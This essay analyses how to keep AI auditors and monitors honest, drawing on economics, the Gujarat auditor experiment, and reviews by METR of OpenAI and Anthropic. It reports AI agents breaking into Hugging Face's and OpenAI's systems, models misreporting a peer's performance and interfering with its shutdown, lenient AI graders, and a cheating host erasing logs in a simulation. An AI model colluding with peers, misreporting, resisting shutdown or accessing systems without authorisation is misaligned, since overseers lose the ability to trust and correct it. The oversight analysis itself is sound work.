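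Under SAFE's timetable, a member that noticed the breach at once would have reported it within about a week. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life were in danger, but it is less clear that the bill covers a case like this. It requires reports of stolen models, catastrophic harm, certain deceptions by a model, and "loss of control", which it does not define. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add containment wording because of the Hugging Face attack. Unauthorised access to anyone else's system would be a clearer trigger for reporting, and the SAFE draft already uses it.

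The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe reasonably that an incident has occurred. A company that never reads its agents' logs may therefore miss a breach for months without breaking the deadline. If the law punishes slow reports but not slow discovery, a company's safest legal course is to look less closely. A better rule would start the 72 hours when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident, and would set a minimum for how much of its agents' activity a developer must review. At the bill's rate of $1 million a day, twelve weeks without a report would then cost a company up to about $80 million, enough to pay for extensive review of its agents' logs.

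## Checking the inspectors

A law can require a developer to review its agents' logs, but somebody then has to check the review. The checker may be lazy, afraid of losing the work, or fond of the people being checked. Appointing a second checker to watch the first raises the same doubts about the second. The Roman poet Juvenal described this problem in a satire, where he wrote that a clever wife whose husband set guards on her would start by seducing the guards.

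### Rivals who watch one another

A chain of inspectors has to end with someone whom nobody inspects. James Madison offered a solution in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the new US Constitution. He argued that each branch of government should be able to resist the others. The president can veto a bill, for example, and Congress can refuse the president money. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. People in office want to keep their own power, so they will object when another branch takes some of it, even if they aren't virtuous.

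Madison also wrote that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". The Constitution therefore forbids Congress from cutting a sitting judge's salary.

Rivals fail to check one another when their interests align. Opposing political parties may agree on electoral boundaries that protect both sides' incumbents. Two AI developers that inspected each other might each be lenient in the hope of similar treatment later, and two copies of the same model may not be rivals.

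### How the inspected win over their inspectors

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and gives each of five firms $100 million a year. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over $5, but each firm can afford a large legal team, so the regulator hears almost entirely from the firms. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

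AI has a few large developers and a very large public, so Stigler's argument applies to it fairly well. But people who expect a catastrophe have a strong reason to organise, unlike customers facing a $5 loss.

Jean Tirole modelled the individual inspector in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal employs a supervisor to watch a delegate, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the delegate wants hidden. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't invent any.

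Suppose a firm would lose 100 if the proof came out. It will spend up to 100 to keep the proof hidden. Secret payments are awkward, so perhaps only 60 of that reaches the inspector. The principal can then keep the inspector honest by paying slightly more than 60 for each proof. If the principal doubles the fine to 200, the firm can offer the inspector 120, so the reward has to double as well. Becker's advice to raise fines therefore has a hidden cost when the enforcer relies on an inspector.

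The principal could also reduce what the firm has at stake, which lowers the bribe it would pay but weakens deterrence. If inspectors *can* invent evidence, large rewards also give them a reason to threaten to frame innocent firms.

An inspector's hope of a job at the firm, or of another contract next year, can influence a report as a bribe would, even if nobody says anything improper.

### Planting violations to keep a monitor honest

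Inspectors can also fail through idleness. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) considers a worker who always works because a monitor is watching. The monitor soon realises there is nothing to find, stops looking, and reports every day that the worker worked. The reports are true until the worker notices that nobody is looking and stops working. Paying the monitor for each violation doesn't help, because the monitor earns nothing when the worker behaves well.

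Rahman's solution is for the principal to arrange a few violations in secret. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Each morning the principal privately tells the worker whether to work or to shirk. On a random 10 percent of days, the instruction is to shirk.
2. The monitor doesn't know the instruction. Looking at what the worker does costs the monitor $5 in effort.
3. In the evening the monitor reports either "worked" or "shirked".
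4. The principal compares the report with the secret instruction. A report of shirking earns $100 if the instruction was to shirk, and a report of work earns $11.11 if the instruction was to work. A report that doesn't match earns nothing.
5. On a day when the instruction was to work, the worker gets a bonus only if the monitor reports work. The worker therefore has a reason to obey, as long as the monitor is looking.

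| What the monitor does | Average pay per day | Cost of looking | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "worked" without looking | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Always reports "shirked" without looking | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Looks, and reports the truth | $20 | $5 | $15 |

A monitor gets the same reward either way if it guesses, and a larger one if it looks. The principal already knows the right answer, so it doesn't need a second monitor to check the first.

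The principal loses a tenth of the worker's output to the planted violations, but can reduce this loss by planting fewer. If the principal plants shirking on only 1 percent of days, a reward of $1,000 for spotting it gives the monitor the same incentive. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement. The principal can get as close as it likes to a worker who always works, but it must plant some shirking, since otherwise the monitor would again have nothing to find.

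The scheme depends on secrecy. If the worker tells the monitor what the day's instruction was, the monitor can collect the reward without looking. The principal also has to be honest, because it could avoid paying the reward by denying that it had planted a violation. Giving a third party a sealed list of the planted violations beforehand would settle such disputes.

Airports use a simpler version. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary luggage and records whether the screener notices. This keeps screeners alert even though real bombs are extremely rare.

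### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many polluting factories had to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 factories over two years, and about half of them, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

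| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who rechecked the readings | Usually nobody | Independent technical staff, for a random sample |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing | Extra pay in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

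The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they told the truth more often under the new one. Since they were the same people, the difference must have come from the system rather than their character.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely factories differ from one another), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. A factory that expects a truthful audit has a reason to clean up, because it can no longer buy a good reading for less than the cost of pollution-control equipment.

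The experimenters made several changes at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. Any one change might have achieved little alone. Random assignment would not stop a lazy auditor from inventing numbers, and rechecks might not deter an auditor whose clients all wanted false numbers.

### Whether AI models go easy on one another

An AI model that audits another model doesn't depend on having its contract renewed, but it may still be lenient without getting anything in return. Several recent experiments suggest that some models are. Tirole's remedy of paying the inspector more than the bribe is useless against this kind of leniency.

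In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the answers. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so this problem may get worse.

A model can also be too lenient when it reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Dipika Khullar and colleagues found that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it for review. Telling a model that the action was its own did not have the same effect. A simple remedy is to hold every review in a fresh conversation.

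Yujin Potter and colleagues tested something closer to loyalty in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. Without being told to protect the other model, some misreported its performance or interfered with the shutdown, and they did this more when they had a record of working well with it. The situations were artificial, and the models may have been continuing a familiar science-fiction plot. These caveats matter for explaining the behaviour, but a false performance score is useless to an overseer whatever caused it.

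The AI readers that were too charitable towards the Hugging Face attackers may be a real case of such leniency. METR worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together could make collusion more salient to a reader, though it found no specific sign that the readers had lied. But METR didn't compare these readers with any from another developer, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been favouring models like itself, or it may be just as charitable to others.

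Anthropic relies on Claude to check Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) even includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from its models. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't reassure anyone who doesn't trust Claude.

A more important use is in searching for misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests:

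1. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents.
2. In August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that this search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.
4. This search found the same four incidents again, and no others as serious.

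The four known incidents served, by accident, as planted violations. The search found all four, but a search that caught only 47 percent of incidents would still do so about one time in twenty. The company also knew about the four when it designed the search. Several hundred planted incidents, unknown to whoever designed the search, would have been a much better test.

Planting violations is easier with AI monitors than with human ones, because nobody has to break a rule. An overseer can mix transcripts that people have already labelled into those a monitor reads, though the planted cases have to look like real ones. Nobody knows whether a reward would make an AI monitor try harder, so the main purpose would be to measure how many violations it catches and replace it if it catches too few. Even 20 planted cases are informative, because a monitor that catches 80 percent of violations has only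 about a 7 percent chance of spotting 19 or more of them.

The same method could show whether models favour their own kind. Researchers could collect transcripts of similar misconduct by models from several developers, then give them all to reader models from each developer. With 200 transcripts of each kind, a reader's catch rates for its own kind and for the others would rarely differ by more than 7 or 8 percentage points by chance alone. A larger gap would be good evidence of favouritism, provided other readers found both sets equally hard.

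### When the host cheats

A monitor usually works on a platform whose owner may keep the only log and decide every complaint. In Study 4 of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when that owner is dishonest.

The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had four agents, including the troublemaker Anchor, and in half the runs it hosted the town. As host, it ran the software that blocked crimes, held the log and judged complaints. In some runs, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log, and had its agents accuse innocent outsiders at regular intervals. It enforced the rules honestly against everyone else.

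The alternative to a host was a shared record. Each organisation kept its own copy and checked every signed action. An action took effect only if the other organisations' copies accepted it, and a complaint against an agent succeeded only if the organisations it did *not* belong to could find the crime. No organisation could therefore clear its own side. Each arrangement had five runs of two simulated days:

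| Arrangement | Crimes | Complaints against C's agents upheld | False accusations by C upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts honestly | 0 | No crimes to report | None made |
| C hosts and cheats | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, nobody cheats | 0 | No crimes to report | None made |
| Shared record, C tries the same cheats | 0 | No crimes to report | 0 of 55 |

The honest host did as well as the shared record, so a central authority can work if it is honest. But the other organisations can't tell whether a host is honest.

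The researchers wrote the cheats themselves and expected these results from the design, so the experiment mostly shows that the mechanism works as its designers intended.

Victims of the corrupt host kept complaining and did not try to strike back, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had thought they would either give up or retaliate. On the first day, agents of the two honest organisations suffered 11 crimes and made 3 complaints. On the second, they suffered 21 crimes and made 24 complaints, although no complaint had yet succeeded. Nobody proposed expelling an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. Even C's own agents made 15 of the 42 complaints, because Anchor attacked its colleagues more often than it attacked outsiders.

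AI agents like these would be poor at noticing a corrupt enforcer, but a person looking at the totals would almost certainly spot one. A judge that always rules in favour of its own side needs investigating. Complainants should therefore be able to publish their complaints somewhere the host doesn't control.

The experiment did not test all the limits of the shared record. Only one organisation cheated, it never tried to block its rivals' legitimate actions, and nobody attacked the record itself. The record can also be used to judge only actions with a fixed meaning, such as a command to steal credits, so agents could still mislead one another in ordinary conversation.

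### What OpenAI let METR investigate

Auditors of AI companies are in a similar position to the visitors in that town, because the company holds the logs. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation illustrate this.

METR had published its own idea of a proper investigation a day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR wanted, which makes a comparison possible:

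| What METR said investigators need | What its team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
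| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |

The agreed scope was seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The scope did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and most of the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

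OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR had secured the right to describe the terms, and it says that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

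METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits from OpenAI to run its AI readers. The credits are a smaller problem than a fee, since the investigators spent them all on the investigation, though the work still depended on OpenAI's generosity.

OpenAI could choose whether to invite METR again. METR says that it relies on good relationships with companies, that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Tirole's model covers this situation, although nobody offered a bribe, because the supervisor values something that only the supervised party can give.

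OpenAI also deserves some credit. After a first visit of two days, it invited the team back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and the collection of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. A company that only wanted to look open could have stopped after the first visit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer relationship with Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks from its own models and asks outsiders to review them. METR's reviews are not especially mild, which is some evidence that the relationship has not made it timid.

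In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

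The August report covered several kinds of risk, including misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

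The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the private version.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess the company's argument but not check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments.

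Anthropic published a critical review that it could have blocked, which counts in its favour. But a veto makes it hard to draw conclusions from a series of reviews. If a company blocked the worst of four reviews, readers would see three moderate ones and would not know that a fourth existed. An auditor who cannot publish everything should at least have an unconditional right to say that the company has blocked something.

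METR's newer terms partly do this. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which would publish its results. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR can now disclose whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied heavily on the redacted material.

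The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

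That is a respectable reason, and possibly a good one for safety, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. With more access, the auditor has formed a better-informed opinion, but outsiders can't check it, so they need to know how far to trust the auditor.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, for four main reasons:

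- Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself says, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Rules for accountants would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.
- METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
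- A bank can't send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The funding argument is the weakest of these, because Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the charity's grant to RAND for METR. The argument about social ties is better, though METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that friendship has not silenced it. Evaluators may still criticise their friends more gently, or fail to suspect something that a stranger would. A small staff matters less if evaluators choose their sample well, as the people who checked the auditors did in Gujarat, but 35 people could not cover several developers at once.

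METR can't answer the last point by itself. Even if its staff are honest, they know that the company can replace them with a more lenient inspector. Madison worried that judges would be independent only in name if the legislature controlled their salaries, and he would have said the same of METR's staff.

Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore offer only an opinion, and developing better methods requires evidence that other researchers can see and dispute.

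In Gujarat, someone who doubted a reading could check it by climbing the same chimney with another instrument. The biggest difference with AI is that nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe by measuring it again.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

A second team can check some of the claims AI companies make, much as it could repeat a chimney reading. It can reread a sample of logs, count how many planted violations a monitor catches, or look up who approved the restart of a test. These checks don't show whether a model is safe, but they would easily expose false claims about the facts they cover. Auditors could therefore start with them while researchers debate how to measure the rest.

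According to Anthropic, the companies that signed a recent White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors. But under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors before the experiment. A verifier could lose its licence, but it would also know that its client could hire a more agreeable rival the next year.

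Each of the Gujarat changes has a plausible equivalent for AI:

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI companies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public official assigns a licensed verifier to each developer | There may be only a few qualified verifiers |
| Payment from a central fund | Developers pay a levy, and the official pays the verifiers | The official could come to favour the industry |
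| Random rechecks | A second verifier repeats part of the work | More people would see commercial secrets |
| Pay for accuracy | Bonuses for finding planted or later-confirmed violations | No agreed measure of accuracy for judgements about overall risk |

The money is not a serious obstacle. If the five largest developers each paid $40 million a year, the fund could employ 400 specialists at $500,000 each. $40 million is about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Finding 400 suitable people would be much harder, and many would come from the companies they were auditing or hope to work there later. A ban on joining an audited company for a year or two would help, though it would also deter some good candidates.

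With only three or four verifiers, a developer would soon know them all, even if they were assigned at random. Random assignment would still take away the developer's power to dismiss a verifier, but the assigning official would then hold that power, so someone should check the official too. Publishing the draw, the results of rechecks and every redaction would let the developers, the verifiers and the public all do some of that checking. These groups want different things, which Madison's circle requires.
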